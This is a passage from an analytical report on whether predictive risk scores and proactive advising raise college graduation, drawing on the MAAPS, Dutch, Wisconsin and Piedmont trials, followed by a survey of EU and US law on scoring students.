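The trial was called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). Georgia State led it with a federal grant and invited Ithaka S+R to evaluate it. The other universities were Arizona State, Iowa State, Michigan State, Ohio State, Oregon State, Purdue, Central Florida, Kansas, Texas at Austin and the University of California, Riverside.

In summer 2016 the universities identified about 20,000 students who were eligible for Pell Grants, the first in their families to attend college, or both. Ithaka S+R randomly selected 10,946 of them and randomly assigned each to the program or a control group. After it removed those who turned out not to qualify, 10,489 remained, with 5,239 in the program and 5,250 in the control group.

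Each student in the program got a dedicated adviser, usually with 150 students or fewer, who helped the student plan courses through to a degree and made contact when an alert appeared. The control group got the university's usual advising. The ten other universities ran the program for three years, and Georgia State kept it going longer.

The evaluators compared everyone assigned to the program, including students who never met their new adviser, with everyone assigned to the control group. This avoids the problem in Lackner's data, where students who accepted help differed from those who did not. But it shrinks the measured effect wherever few students took part. At four universities, between a third and a half of the program's students had not met their adviser in person by the end of the second year.

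### Results after six years

The table gives the main results from Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, published in 2023. Graduation means earning a bachelor's degree from any college, including one the student transferred to. Persistence means having a degree or being enrolled at least half time in spring 2022.

| | Students | Graduated: control | Graduated: program | Persisted: control | Persisted: program |
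|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven universities | 10,037 | 70% | 70% | 77% | 76% |
| First-generation students | 5,315 | 69% | 68% | 76% | 74% |
| UC Riverside | 995 | 78% | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 418 | 55% | 70% | 66% | 77% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 520 | 68% | 69% | 79% | 78% |

Overall, the program made no difference. The trial was large enough to rule out an average gain in graduation rates of more than about 2 percentage points. At eight of the ten universities other than Georgia State, students in the program graduated slightly less often than the control group, though each of those gaps could easily be due to chance.

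Earlier results had looked better. *Proactive Advising*, a page by the University Innovation Alliance, to which all eleven universities belonged, reports positive results at five campuses as of fall 2019. But Ithaka S+R found that early gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded by the end of the fourth year.

The lower persistence of first-generation students and of students at Riverside is only weak evidence of the discouragement that Lackner suspected. The program's effect on first-generation students did not differ reliably from its effect on other students, and their graduation rates were about the same. At Riverside the gap came mostly from one term, spring 2022, when 38 students in the control group were still enrolled without a degree, compared with 20 in the program. A student who skipped that term and returned in the fall would count as having left.

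In the trial's 2019 survey, students in the program rated their overall satisfaction with advising at 4.1, compared with 3.7 in the control group, and said they had a better understanding of how to find their way around the university. Only about 8 percent of students replied, and high-performing students were more likely to do so. Even if the ratings were typical of all students, the greater satisfaction did not lead to more degrees.

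A smaller trial had similar results. Three colleges, including Fresno State and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, increased their use of advising technology and their contact with students. Campus Technology's *Tech Not a Cure-all in Student Advising* (2019) reports that this changed students' experience only modestly, and that neither Fresno State nor Charlotte saw statistically significant effects.

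### Could Georgia State's result be chance?

At Georgia State, 68 percent of the program's students graduated, compared with 61 percent of the control group. If the program had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1.8 percent of the time (p = 0.018). The evaluators counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

With eleven universities, a significance threshold of 0.10 is very loose. If the program had no effect at any of them, there would be a 69 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) that at least one would show a "significant" effect on graduation, and an 18 percent chance that at least one would show a result as extreme as Georgia State's. Ithaka S+R corrected for this problem when it compared subgroups of students but not when it compared universities. Applying the same correction to the eleven graduation results would raise Georgia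 State's p-value to about 0.20, which is above even the 0.10 threshold.

The evaluators also reported that the program's effect was 8 points larger at Georgia State than elsewhere, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) below 1 point. That standard error can hardly be right, because the one for Georgia State's effect alone is 3 points, and comparing that effect with a second estimate can only add uncertainty.

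Still, Georgia State had designed the program and run it longest, so in 2016 it was the university where the program seemed most likely to work. That is a reason to judge its result separately from the other ten, in which case p = 0.018 is fairly good evidence. Ithaka S+R's *Four Years Later* adds that by the fourth year the program's students had grade point averages 0.16 higher and nearly six more credits. These earlier gains provide less independent support than they seem to, because they come from the same students. If the random draw happened to put stronger students in the program, they would have been ahead at every check.

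I think the program probably helped at Georgia State, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. The harm at Riverside, where p was 0.06, also met the evaluators' standard, so anyone who accepts the Georgia State gain for that reason must accept the harm too.

### Longer delivery, more help or a better system

Ithaka S+R points out that Georgia State delivered the program for six years and the others for three, though its report also says in one place that the program ended at Georgia State in spring 2020, which would make it four. The longer program could explain Georgia State's lead, and gains at Oregon State and Purdue did fade after the program ended there. But Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* shows that Georgia State's early gains came mainly from students who had struggled academically at the start, and that it was already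 ahead in the first year, when all eleven universities were running the program, so the program's length cannot explain that early lead.

The organization of advising is a more likely explanation. At Georgia State, the new adviser was a student's only adviser. At eight other universities, students kept their old adviser and got the new one as well, and they often preferred the old one or were unsure what the new one was for. Some universities had no working alert system for the first half of the program. Six lost staff, which pushed caseloads well above 150. Only one other university used a single adviser, and it was also short of advisers and late with its alerts, so the trial is not a good test of whether Georgia State's approach would work elsewhere.

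Nearly all of the gain at Georgia State went to Black students. In the control group, their graduation rate was 13 percentage points lower than that of other students, while in the program there was no gap. The control group's gap casts some doubt on the university's 2020 claim that race no longer predicted success there, although the trial covered only low-income and first-generation students and counted degrees from any college.

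Georgia State's alerts do not use race, so the university cannot have used them to aim the program at Black students. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students benefited more because they received more help. Over four years, advisers recorded an average of 47 actions for each Black student in the program and 42 for each of the others. That 11 percent difference seems far too small to explain a gain of 15 points instead of 1. The difference in gains is unlikely to be pure chance, but the evaluators began looking at Black students separately only in 2021, at the alliance's request.

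Black students did not gain at the other ten universities either. Across all eleven, Black students in the program had a graduation rate about 3 percentage points higher than those in the control group, and a third of these students were at Georgia State. These figures imply that at the other ten, Black students' graduation rate was about 3 points lower in the program than in the control group, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

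The trial is also relevant to the fear that software like Navigate pushes Black students out of the sciences. In spring 2020, 16 percent of the Black students in Georgia State's part of the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or math, the same share as among the other students. This is reassuring, but a stronger test would follow students who started in those fields and compare how many left.

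### A trial of a package

Students qualified for the trial based on their family's income or education, and risk scores did not determine who got an adviser. The program combined smaller adviser caseloads, degree planning, alerts and calls from an adviser, so the trial's results show only their combined effect. A student who graduated because her adviser had time to see her would count as a success for the program even if she never triggered an alert.

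Georgia State's result is even weaker evidence about the effect of prediction, because advisers for its control group also used student data and contacted students without waiting to be asked, though less intensively. The 7-point gain is therefore the effect of adding more help to a system that already had alerts. To learn what the prediction adds, researchers have to vary the prediction and keep the help the same, as some other studies have done.

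Many of the universities never got the alerts working properly, so the disappointing average does not show that alerts are useless. It does show what a college can expect if it adopts a package like this with the staff turnover and patchy data that most colleges have. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that paid for the later follow-up, judged the study well conducted but noted that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after they had published the two-year results.

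### What the advisers knew

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the advising at Georgia State depended on the advisers' own judgment. It uses logs of 5,269 meetings that five advisers held with students in the program over four years. For each meeting, the adviser chose from a list of 20 actions, such as recommending a schedule or referring the student to career counseling, and could add a comment.

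The researchers tested whether advisers acted on information that an algorithm would not have. They paired students whose records, leaving out race, were nearly identical at enrollment. A computer then randomly swapped or kept the advisers' actions within each pair, and repeated this many times. If the actions reflected only the records, either student in a pair was equally likely to receive either action, so the real actions should match the students' later results about as well as the swapped ones. If the real actions matched better than nearly all the swapped versions, something beyond the records must connect the advisers' actions to the results.

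Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of students, an adviser warned one student about her progress, and exactly one of the two then had a bad term. If the warnings depended only on the records, the warned student would be the one with the bad term in about 50 pairs. If she had the bad term in 70 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Five of the 20 actions passed this test:

| Action | Linked to |
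|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | High grades that term |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Lower grades that term |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Lower grades that term |
| Discussing problems with progress | Lower grades that term |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolling the next term |

These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions the researchers analyzed, or 67 percent, so the researchers estimate that about two in three actions were plausibly aimed at particular students using information no algorithm had. That estimate counts every use of the five, even though advisers recommended a schedule, for example, to most students by default.

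Schechtman and colleagues showed mathematically that passing the test cannot prove that an adviser used expert judgment. The same pattern could arise if the adviser's action itself changed the student's results, for better or worse. It could also arise if a student who already planned to return asked for help with her schedule, which probably explains part of the link between schedules and enrollment.

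The three links to lower grades could mean that advisers' actions harmed students, but the comments suggest that advisers were responding to students' existing problems. The most common reason they gave for asking a student to make an appointment was that the student had missed one or never booked one.

A computer can also count missed appointments, however. The test's larger weakness is that it compared advisers with an algorithm that used only students' records at enrollment, while Georgia State's real system also had their college grades and course registrations. If an alert about a failed course led an adviser to discuss a student's progress, the test could treat that discussion as information that no algorithm had. Schechtman and colleagues could not check whether this had happened because they did not have access to the trial's risk scores.

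The comments are better evidence than the 67 percent because they describe advising that no risk score would have prompted. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was in college mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, and the adviser set out to find classes that would inspire the student. Two students wanted to put off math, and an adviser supported the one who gave a good reason and pressed the other to take the course.

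The logs cover only students in the program, so they cannot show whether the control group's advisers, who had more students each, learned as much about them. The logs also cannot show that this knowledge produced the gain in graduation. The researchers tested each of the 20 adviser actions in a student's first year for a link to graduation within four years, and none passed the test.

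## Three tests of whether the prediction itself helps

The trial at Georgia State and ten other universities could not separate the effect of the alerts from that of the extra advising. A Dutch university came closer by varying the information its student counselors received. Wisconsin's public schools allow a rougher comparison between students with nearly equal scores but different labels. A community college in Virginia reported the largest gains, but it introduced the predictions and the extra help at the same time.

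### Dutch counselors with and without risk information

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized field experiment at a large Dutch university. The experiment compared counseling with and without an early warning system that gave counselors risk information about individual first-year students. The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counseling that used it neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance.

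This study comes closest of the three to isolating the effect of the forecast, because it changed the information counselors had but not the number of counselors. The abstract gives no effect size or margin of error, so a small benefit remains possible.

An accurate forecast could fail to help for several reasons. The counselors may already have known from grades who was struggling. They may have learned who was at risk but had no new help to offer. Or counseling may not work for these students, even when a counselor finds them early. Plak and colleagues suggest that counselors might also need feedback they can act on and recommendations for how to counsel students.

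Accuracy is a poor sign of usefulness once staff act on the scores. Suppose a system flags 100 students, 60 of whom would leave if nobody stepped in. If advisers persuade 20 of the 60 to stay, only 40 leave, and the system looks less accurate than it would if the advisers had achieved nothing.

### Students on either side of a cut-off in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored schoolchildren, but it sorted them with the same kind of model and cut-off that universities use. It ran from 2012 to 2023, long enough for researchers to see who graduated. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 eighth graders whose outcomes were known.

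The state estimated each student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 inputs, including test scores, race and family income. It labeled about 11 percent of students high risk, 6 percent moderate risk and the rest low risk. School counselors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and just under 70 percent of high-risk students. The labels sorted students by risk, but most of the high-risk labels were false alarms.

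As with the flagged students at CUNY, comparing graduation rates across labels cannot show whether the labels helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, which compares students just above and just below a cut-off. Students were labelled high risk if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5 percent. A student at 75.4 percent and another at 75.6 have practically the same prospects, but only the first gets the label. If students just below the cut-off graduate noticeably more often than students just above it, the label probably made the difference.

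The researchers studied the 1,888 students who scored within one point of the cut-off, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, which was also uncertain.

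The study cannot distinguish a gain of 5 points from no gain at all, so it does not show that the effect is very small. A gain that large is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

Even a reliable gap would not show that the system raised the state's graduation rate. Students just above the line had a moderate-risk label, so the comparison does not include students without a warning. The gap could also appear if the labels only changed which students got help. Suppose a counselor has time for one of two similar students, and her help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. With the labels, she helps the high-risk student and a 5-point gap appears. Without them, she might have chosen at random, and just as many students would have graduated.

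Trials that assign whole schools avoid this problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in three Midwestern states, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools set up an early warning system, and after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Little is known about what happened after students were labeled. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The scores also had the same bias as Virginia's course model. Among students who were equally likely to graduate, the system gave white students lower scores than others, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white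 students first.

### A school's record instead of a student's

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about a student and another only on facts about her school and district, such as its size, average test scores and local income. They used each model to pick the 11 percent of students at highest risk from a test group of about 40,000. Of the students picked with individual data, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent of those picked with school and district data alone.

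The researchers conclude that helping the students on the simpler list would raise the state's graduation rate by just as much. They assume that help adds the same number of percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Each list has about 4,400 students, so help that adds 5 points would produce about 220 more graduates with either list.

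The assumption matters a great deal. The individual list includes about 1,700 students who would not graduate without help, and the school list about 1,400. If help instead led one in eight of them to graduate, the individual list would produce about 215 more graduates and the school list about 175. But students on the school list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. The financial aid reminders in New York worked least well on the students least likely to act.

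The school list also misses struggling students in successful districts. About a tenth of the test students were not on the list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-funded schools, whose staff are more likely to have time for them.

A list of schools has the clear advantage of suggesting different remedies. A state can give a school smaller classes or a better building, which it can't do for a single student. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using school or district data is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

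The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and the researchers caution against applying it to places such as New York City. It applies only loosely to a single university, since all the students attend the same institution. The nearest equivalent would be to offer help in courses that many students fail, without first deciding which students need it. Piedmont Virginia Community College began this way.

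### Tutors and advisers in the classroom at Piedmont

*Meeting People Where They Are* (Bird and Castleman, 2026) reports on a trial at Piedmont, in Charlottesville, that ran for three semesters from fall 2023 to fall 2024. The college has about 5,300 students, roughly 80 percent of them part-time. It chose introductory courses in math, English, biology and Spanish in which about a third of students had recently earned a D or F, withdrawn or not finished. Bird and Castleman randomly assigned 27 course sections to get extra help and 25 to continue as usual, with 1,133 enrollments in all.

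In the sections with extra help, a tutor attended every class, and advisers visited regularly to help with problems such as work schedules, food and transportation. In the first three weeks, the college's student success staff used earlier grades and activity on the course website to list students who might struggle. Instructors then corrected the list based on what they had seen in class, aiming to select about half the section. From week four, the instructor, tutor and advisers contacted the students on the list, and around week eight they revised it. Students in the other sections could get the same tutoring and advising, but only by going to a campus office.

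The table gives the gains with and without adjustment for differences between the two groups of students, sections and instructors.

| | Usual sections | Gain, adjusted (points) | Gain, unadjusted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met a tutor for the course | 8% | +31 | +27 |
| Met an adviser for the course | 0.4% | +29 | +27 |
| Passed with a C or better | 65% | +5.0 | +4.1 |
| Withdrew from the course | 14% | −4.6 | −5.0 |
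| Still enrolled next semester, or graduated | 77% | +10.1 | +9.3 |
| Still enrolled a year later, or graduated | 61% | +10.8 | +8.7 |

The increase in tutoring and advising is clear. The gain in passing is much less certain, because it is significant only at the 10 percent level when adjusted and not significant at that level when unadjusted. Instructors also knew which sections had extra help, and presumably graded their own students.

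Generous grading cannot directly explain why more students came back the next semester. That gain is large and hardly depends on the adjustment. But Bird and Castleman (2025), in *The Impact of Student Success Predictions and Dedicated Course Supports*, registered the trial in April 2025, four months after the last treated semester ended. The registration lists passing and withdrawing as the main outcomes and does not mention persistence. Researchers who choose an outcome after the fact may report the one that happened to look best. A 10-point effect from a single course is also surprising, though treated students saw tutors and advisers more often about their other courses.

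### How much of Piedmont's gain came from the list

The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from prediction, because every treated section got all three components named in the registration (early predictions, tutors and advisers). No section got the list alone, or the tutors without it. Bird and Castleman say they cannot isolate the effect of the targeted outreach.

A rough estimate can still set an upper limit on how much of the 5-point gain in passing is due to good selection. In a section of 22 students, about 8 would not pass without extra help. A random list of 11 students would include 4 of those 8 on average, while a perfect list of 11 would include all of them. If the help works equally well for each of the 8 and does nothing for students who are not on the list, a random list would produce half the gain of a perfect one. Good selection could therefore account for at most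 2.5 of the 5 points.

A more realistic list might include 6 of the 8, in which case selection would account for about 1.7 points. Some of that would be due to the instructors, who corrected the list from their own observations. Selection could account for more if instructors chose the failing students who would respond best to help.

It could also be lower, because some of the help reached students who were not on the list. Listed students were 31 percentage points more likely to meet a tutor than the others in their section. Bird and Castleman give the rate for the others as 7.7 percent, but this seems to be a mistake, since that is the figure for the usual sections. About a third of all students in treated sections met a tutor, so roughly half of the listed students and nearly a fifth of the others must have done so. Advisers, by contrast, saw almost no one who was not on the list.

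The results for new students also suggest that the gains did not depend mainly on past data. Staff had no earlier grades for these students, yet the students had the largest estimated gain, 31.5 points in the share earning at least a B. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 164 enrollments. The same analysis also estimates that new students' persistence rose 27 points from a base of 77 percent, which is impossible because it would exceed 100 percent.

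Persistence also rose more among returning students with a grade point average below 2.0, by an estimated 21 points compared with 10 for students with better grades. So having a tutor and an adviser in the room, unlike the reminders in New York, may help the weakest students most. The Piedmont group was small, at 127 enrollments, but a college would need only a list of grades to act on this result.

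Contacting students without changing the help they are offered does not seem to be enough. Bird and Castleman cite an earlier trial in which more than 21,000 students at colleges like Piedmont got personalized text messages encouraging them to use tutoring, advising and financial aid. The messages had no detectable effect on grades, credits or degrees. This supports their view that the staff needed to be in the classroom, but it does not show whether the list was also necessary.

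### More help or better aim

The Piedmont program cost $203,797, or about $357 per treated student. The budget covered advisers, tutors and extra pay for instructors, with no separate amount for the predictions. Bird and her co-authors estimated that a college spends $300,000 a year on predictive analytics, which would pay for Piedmont's program for about 840 students. The comparison is not entirely fair, since colleges buy the software for other purposes too. Piedmont, for example, used Navigate to record who met with tutors and advisers.

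Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a mathematical version of the case for spending on help. His prediction-access ratio divides the benefit of helping slightly more people by the benefit of predicting slightly better. When help is very scarce, the ratio is large even if the model explains as little as 1 percent of the variation in outcomes. Expanding help is then the better use of money if:

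√(share of variation the model explains) ≥ (cost of expanding help ÷ cost of improving prediction) × share of people already helped

Suppose a college's model explains 16 percent of the variation in which students stay, and its advisers can help 5 percent of students. Helping another 1 percent of students is then a better use of money than making the model explain another 1 percent of the variation, unless it costs more than eight times as much.

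*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies the same ratio to programs that look for the people in greatest need. A program that can check everyone will find them all without prediction. A tutor who attends every class comes close to this, because she can see which students aren't following.

Defenders of risk scores reply that most colleges can't put a tutor in every class, so they have to decide where to direct their help. A college that gives up its scores will still favor some students. If it waits for students to ask, it favors those who know how to, which is probably a bad way to decide. In Piedmont's usual sections, fewer than one student in twelve met a tutor for the course, though about a third did not pass.

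The reply is sound, but it gives vendors only limited support. Perdomo's result concerns small improvements to a model that already predicts something, so it is an argument against paying for a better list, not against having one. Most colleges are choosing between an expensive score and a cheap substitute. At Wisconsin–Milwaukee, EAB's model found more of the students who were going to leave than a ranking by grades did. Finding these students helps only if advisers can then change what happens to them, which they apparently could not do in the Dutch experiment.

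### Whether knowing creates a duty to act

Paul Prinsloo and Sharon Slade, who write about the ethics of using student data, argue that a college that knows a student is at risk has an obligation to act. The argument is strong because the college collected the data, often without the student's knowledge, and justified doing so by saying it would help her. If it then does nothing to help, she has given up some privacy for no benefit.

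Colleges can't help every student they flag. An adviser with 280 flagged students and time for 40 can't be obliged to meet them all. Prinsloo and Slade compare this to medical triage, in which doctors decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. On that view, the college owes each student a fair place in the order rather than a meeting. It then has to justify the order and answer for any bias in the scores that produced it.

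If colleges have a duty to act on what they know, some might be tempted to scrap their risk scores. They would still have students' grades, though, and could hardly claim not to know that a student is failing three courses. The scores add less certain information about less obvious cases. If more than half the flags are false alarms, the college does not know that a flagged student is in trouble, and it may owe her no more than asking how things are going.

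The harder problem is that a college could contact every flagged student and consider its duty done without helping them, if counseling guided by accurate scores leaves dropout unchanged. A duty to act should therefore include finding out whether the action works. Colleges can rarely do this from their own records because, as da Silva and colleagues point out, the records contain plenty of data on students but not on what anyone did to help them.

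TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) describes two randomized trials of support for flagged students at British universities. TASO, a center for evidence on access and success in higher education, recommends that software developers build random assignment into early warning systems. It also wants researchers to test whether an email alone does more than no contact, since colleges have sent many such emails without settling that question.

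Such tests are easier to justify when places are scarce. A college with 280 flagged students and 140 places has to turn half of them away anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as ranking them by unreliable scores. One year would not be enough, because with 140 students in each group, chance alone could produce a gap in dropout rates of up to about 12 percentage points. After four years, that gap would fall to about 6 points.

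## What the law offers a student who has been scored

A student may want to see her risk score, correct it or stop her university from using it. For example, a university's model might give a first-year student a 70 percent risk of dropping out, partly because the university's records leave out two courses she passed elsewhere. She has fairly strong rights to see the score and correct the records if the university is in the European Union, but her rights are weaker in the United States, where she generally cannot go to court to enforce them.

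### Seeing and correcting a score in the European Union

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting her health, reliability, behavior or performance at work. A forecast that a student will leave is clearly a prediction of her behavior. The definition does not mention studying, but its list of examples is not exhaustive.

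The student can ask for a copy of the personal data the university holds about her, which should include the score, and can have inaccurate data corrected. The university has to add the two missing courses, and her next score will probably be lower. The score itself is much harder to correct. Her staying would not show that 70 percent was wrong, because 30 of every 100 students with that score are expected to stay. To show that the model overstates the risk for students like her, she would need their scores and outcomes, which are other people's personal data.

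A student can also object to the scoring. Public universities usually process student data on the ground that they are carrying out a task in the public interest. When profiling rests on that ground, the GDPR lets people object for reasons to do with their own situation, and the university must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. A student who objects successfully would also drop off any list the university uses to offer tutoring.

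The GDPR would have restricted some of the practices in the American cases. It bans the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, or that concern health, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A European university would have needed one of these exceptions to put race into its model, as some of EAB's clients did. The GDPR also bans reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Mount St. Mary's plan to use a self-discovery survey to remove freshmen would probably have broken that rule.

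The ban on ethnic data also makes it hard for a university to check its model's errors by ethnic group. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, already let the makers of some systems use such data to look for bias. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this permission to the makers and users of other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

### When a score is itself a decision

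Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A university can argue that its decisions are not solely automated because its model only produces a number and an adviser decides what to do with it.

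SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made much the same argument and lost in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

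The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not have the information.

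A student whose university buys its scores from a vendor faces the same gap. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice added, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a clear explanation of which of their data the company used and how. If the company claims trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

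These rulings would probably not help the student in the example, because an email from an adviser affects her far less than a refused loan. They would matter if the university barred her from a course or asked her to leave, and nearly always followed the score in such decisions. The court gave no figure for how closely someone must follow a score, so a student would need the university's own records to show how often its staff decided against the score.

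An adviser's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is meaningful. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, reports that courts and data protection authorities expect reviewers to be trained and able to override the system, rather than simply approving its output. Advisers at Georgia State, who supported one student's wish to put off math and resisted another's, would probably meet that standard. Centennial's advisers, who saw a red, yellow or green light and could not tell what it was based on, would find it harder.

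SCHUFA also differs from most vendors of risk scores because it decided for itself how to use people's data. A vendor usually scores students on the university's behalf, so the university owes the student the explanation, even if it has never seen the vendor's model.

Article 22 offers less to a student whom the model fails to flag for help. Nobody tells her that she has missed out on a tutoring place, so she has no reason to ask for her score.

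### Whether the AI Act covers dropout scores

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, sets out the four uses in education that the act lists:

- (a) to "determine access or admission" to an institution, or to assign people to one
- (b) to "evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer a person's learning
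- (c) to assess the "appropriate level of education" for a person
- (d) to monitor and detect "prohibited behaviour of students during tests"

A dropout score estimates whether a student will stay enrolled. It does not measure what she has learned, assess what level suits her, or detect cheating. Read literally, none of the four uses covers it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, support that reading. Under the draft, a system evaluates learning outcomes only if it contributes to a final grade, a qualification or a similar decision. Learning analytics platforms, which track students' progress and give teachers insights, are not high-risk. The Commission's web page *Education and vocational training* gives examples of systems inside and outside the rules, but does not include a dropout score in either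 group.

Utrecht University's staff guide, *High-risk AI*, gives AI learning analytics as an example of a high-risk system. The guide seems to predate the Commission's draft, since it still shows the old starting date for the rules. But its reading is defensible, because a model that uses first-term grades to decide who gets a tutor comes close to evaluating outcomes in order to steer learning, and the draft does not bind courts.

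The act exempts systems on its high-risk list that do only minor work, such as sorting files, unless they profile people. Profiling does not by itself make a system high-risk, but if a court did place a dropout score on the list, the vendor could not claim the exemption by arguing that the score only prepares an adviser's decision.

A student's legal protection depends heavily on how the university uses the score. The table gives the likely position under the CJEU's ruling and the draft guidelines.

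| Use of the score | Automated decision under the GDPR? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser emails everyone on the list | Probably not, because the effect is small | No |
| The university rejects applicants with poor scores | Yes, if staff nearly always follow the score | Yes, use (a) |
| The university keeps students with poor scores out of an advanced course | Probably, if staff nearly always follow the score | Yes, use (a) or (c) |
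| The university presses students with poor scores to leave | Probably, if staff nearly always follow the score | Unclear |

Pressing students to leave, as Mount St. Mary's planned to do, is the hardest use to classify, because the list covers getting into an institution but not removal from one. A university that used an advising product this way might also become its "provider" under the act. Utrecht's guide explains that a university that adapts a system in a way that changes its purpose or risk takes on the maker's duties as well as the user's.

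The act bans one possible input to a student's score. Since February 2, 2025, nobody may use AI in education to infer emotions from biometric data, such as students' facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Duties that start in 2027 or 2030

If a scoring system were high-risk, the university would have to assign trained staff to oversee it, use relevant and representative data, keep logs for at least six months and tell students when the system makes decisions about them. A public university would also have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. A student significantly affected by such a decision could demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

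These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

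A student who began a three-year degree at a public university in September 2026 could therefore graduate in 2029 before the duties applied to the system that scored her. At a private university, they might never apply. Vendors commonly refit their models on new records, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in design.

### Inspecting a score in the United States

The main American law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It lets college students inspect their education records, meaning records that relate directly to them and that the college, or someone acting for it, maintains. A risk score relates directly to a student, and a vendor like EAB acts for the college, so the definition seems to cover the vendor's scores. The law exempts notes that an adviser shows to nobody, but a score on a shared dashboard doesn't meet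 that condition.

The right to see a score is of limited use. The college has 45 days to respond, during which a system that recalculates risk every week would produce six new scores. FERPA does not require the college to keep old scores, although it may not destroy a record while a request to see it is pending. The college must also answer reasonable requests to explain a record, but administrators at several Navigate universities did not know that the model used race at all, so they could hardly have explained a score to a student. FERPA gives students no right to see the model's weights, because they are not a record about any one student.

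If the student thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading, she can ask the college to amend it. If the college refuses, she can have a hearing, and if she loses, she can add a statement to the file. This procedure is meant for clerical errors like the two missing courses. Courts have not let students use it to dispute the judgment behind a grade, and a college would probably argue that a forecast is also a judgment.

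The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue a college for violating FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education within 180 days. The harshest penalty is the loss of the college's federal funds, which is so drastic that the department has traditionally sought voluntary compliance instead.

### Challenging a score because of race

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which covers nearly every American college. A student has her strongest claim if the model uses race as an input, because the college is then openly treating students with identical records differently, and good intentions are not a defense. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at one private and one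 public university. The Court's reasoning makes race hard to defend as an input to a score, though the case did not concern advising.

The same reasoning would make it risky to correct Virginia's course model by adding race, even though the aim would be to help more Black students.

A student has to discover that the model uses race before she can complain about it. Even if she wins, she may recover little, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that people suing under anti-discrimination laws tied to federal funding cannot recover damages for emotional distress. A student who was discouraged by her score and gave up chemistry would probably have to prove a financial loss.

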